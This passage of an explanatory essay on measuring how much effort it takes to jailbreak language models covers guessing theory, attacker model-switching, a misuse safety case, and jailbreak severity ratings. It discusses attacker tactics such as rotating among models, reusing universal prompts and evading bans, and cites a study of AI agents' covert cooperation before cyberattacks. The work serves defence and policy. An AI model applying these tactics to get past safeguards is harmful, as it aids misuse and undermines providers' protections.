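*Multi-user guesswork and brute force security* (Christiansen, Duffy and colleagues, 2014) studies the general form of this problem. V users each choose a secret independently, and the guesser wants to find any U of them. Each guess tests one string for one user.

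With a single secret, guessing from most to least likely is best for any number of guesses. When the guesser needs only some of the secrets, there may be no order that is always best. Christiansen and colleagues prove this with two users who each choose one of three values:

| | Most likely value | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| User 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

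Which user is the weaker target depends on how many guesses the attacker has. An attacker with one guess does best to try user 1, for a 60% chance of success, while one with two guesses does best to use both on user 2, for a 90% chance. Starting with user 1 gives at most 85% after two guesses.

For long secrets, a simple rotation is close to the best possible. The guesser tries every user's most likely string, then every user's second most likely, and so on. If all users choose in the same way, the average number of guesses grows with the length of the secret at a rate set by the Rényi entropy of order

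(V − U + 1)/(V − U + 2)

The order is 1/2 with one user. If the guesser needs only one of the users' secrets, the order is 2/3 with two users and 3/4 with three. As the number of users grows, the order approaches 1, which gives Shannon entropy. So although Shannon entropy is a poor guide to the work of guessing a single user's secret, it is a lower bound on the growth rate for any number of users.

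The table applies this to the earlier example of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time. It omits factors that grow slowly with length.

| Targets, with one success needed | Order | Approximate average guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2^70 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2^62 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2^59 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 2^53 |
| Very many | Close to 1 | 2^50 |

Most of the reduction in the average number of guesses comes from the first few extra targets. A second target cuts the average by a factor of about 200, and a third cuts it by only about another factor of 11. The average for one target is so high because a few very unusual strings take a very large number of guesses. With two targets, the guesser needs that many only if both strings are unusual, which is far less likely.

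An attacker who switches between language models benefits in the same way. In the earlier example, half of all requests have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001, and the average is 505 attempts. Suppose several models have this mix, and a request that is hard on one is no more likely to be hard on another. An attacker who rotates between two models then needs about 262 attempts on average, and one who rotates among three needs about 142.

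If the same requests are hard to jailbreak on every model, switching models doesn't help and the average stays at 505 attempts. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since developers train them to refuse similar things and some jailbreaks work on several of them.

Switching models helps an attacker most when one model's refusals are much weaker than the others'. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for under $300 on two of four leading models and none on the other two, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. This is true for harmful help that any of the models can give. When only the most capable model can give the help, an attacker gains nothing by switching, so only that model's attempt count matters.

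### From effort to expected harm

A provider that knows how much effort an attack takes still has to decide whether that is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a chosen level. The one in the paper covers novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

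Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after a given amount of time. To avoid wasting the testers' time with constant bans, the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

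The result is E(r), the total time a person must spend evading the safeguards to get r answers. If an attacker with an unrestricted model would make Q requests a day, r answers take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker's chance of causing harm is the same at both points:

P_post(r/Q + E(r)) = P_pre(r/Q)

P_pre(t) is the chance of success after t days with the unrestricted model, and P_post(t) is the same chance with the safeguards in place.

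The safeguards therefore delay attackers, and the delay reduces harm because some of them give up. If a is the number of people who try each year, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, the expected yearly harm is

R = a·D·∫ P(t)·f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for the safeguarded model and subtracts the harm to be expected if the model didn't exist. (The paper's formula for the second quantity contains P_pre, apparently by mistake. It should contain the chance of success without any AI.)

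Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers at three a day, which takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds one day per answer, the project takes 120 days. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 120, and nobody succeeds sooner, the safeguards cut the expected harm by seven eighths.

The ban formula can give a value for E(r). With p = 0.001 and d = 0.01, an attacker gets about ten bans per answer. If replacing an account takes a day and the attempts take almost no time, 90 answers take about 900 days. But if the first success gives the attacker a reusable prompt that works 75% of the time, the other 89 answers together lead to less than one ban on average, and the total falls to about ten days. An average number of attempts per answer can therefore greatly overstate the delay if attackers can reuse what they find.

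### When a jailbreak becomes public

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens when someone releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards suddenly stop working. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices still need time to do the rest of the work. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time.

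The three-month figure comes from the chosen inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days, and they leave such threats for future work.

The assumption that a public jailbreak wouldn't change the number of people who try seems especially weak. News of one might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the risk would pass the limit sooner. The estimate of how long people will persist is also uncertain, because it comes from expert judgement about very rare behavior.

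Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unrestricted model. A real attacker could skip a well-guarded question, look up the answer elsewhere or ask another model. The analysis also measures effort in time, but a program that makes attempts overnight takes almost none of the attacker's own time. Results from testers who work by hand could therefore overstate how much the safeguards discourage attackers.

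FAR.AI gives $14,200 as a lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak for the two models its test couldn't break. A novice's budget of just under $30,000 is about twice that, so the bound alone doesn't show that a universal jailbreak is too expensive for a novice.

### Has anyone set a threshold?

The reasoning behind NIST's limit would also work for language models. Suppose a provider expects an attacker to make 100 attempts from each of 20 accounts, or 2,000 in total, and wants the chance of success to stay below 1%. Then p must be below about 0.000005, so an attacker must need an average of at least 200,000 attempts to succeed. If 1,000 such attackers try independently and the provider wants at most a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, the average must be about 200 million.

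NIST can calculate the chance of guessing a six-digit code, but a provider has to measure p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. By the 3/n rule, showing that p is below 0.000005 takes about 600,000 attempts without a success, and the result holds only for the attacks tested.

Anthropic has come close to setting an effort threshold, but without a fixed number. Its June 2026 proposal for rating jailbreaks scores ease of use low if a jailbreak takes skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second try. A more detailed draft from Anthropic combines four scores into a severity level from 0 to 4. Two measure what the attacker gains, and the other two measure how much effort the jailbreak takes to use and how hard it is to obtain.

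On the last of these, a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0, and one that is already public gets full marks. IT Brief New Zealand describes a middle level for jailbreaks that testers can find with standard effort. The effort of finding a jailbreak therefore stops counting once someone publishes it. A published prompt that took 10,000 attempts to find but works immediately when copied would score high on both measures of effort.

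The Frontier Model Forum's proposal of November 2026 also rates individual jailbreaks. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards instead lists defenses that developers already use. Rating a known jailbreak helps a developer decide how quickly to respond, but it doesn't establish how many failed attempts a model should withstand before release.

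In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards to find software flaws. This was much less evidence than a measured count of attempts. By Anthropic's account, one reported method was enough to prompt the controls, however many attempts it took. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and said that other public models could do the same work.

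Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. A 99% block rate means an attacker needs an average of 100 attempts to get past the filter, but Anthropic doesn't say that the government required any particular rate. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has since announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, so the public doesn't know any effort threshold it may contain.
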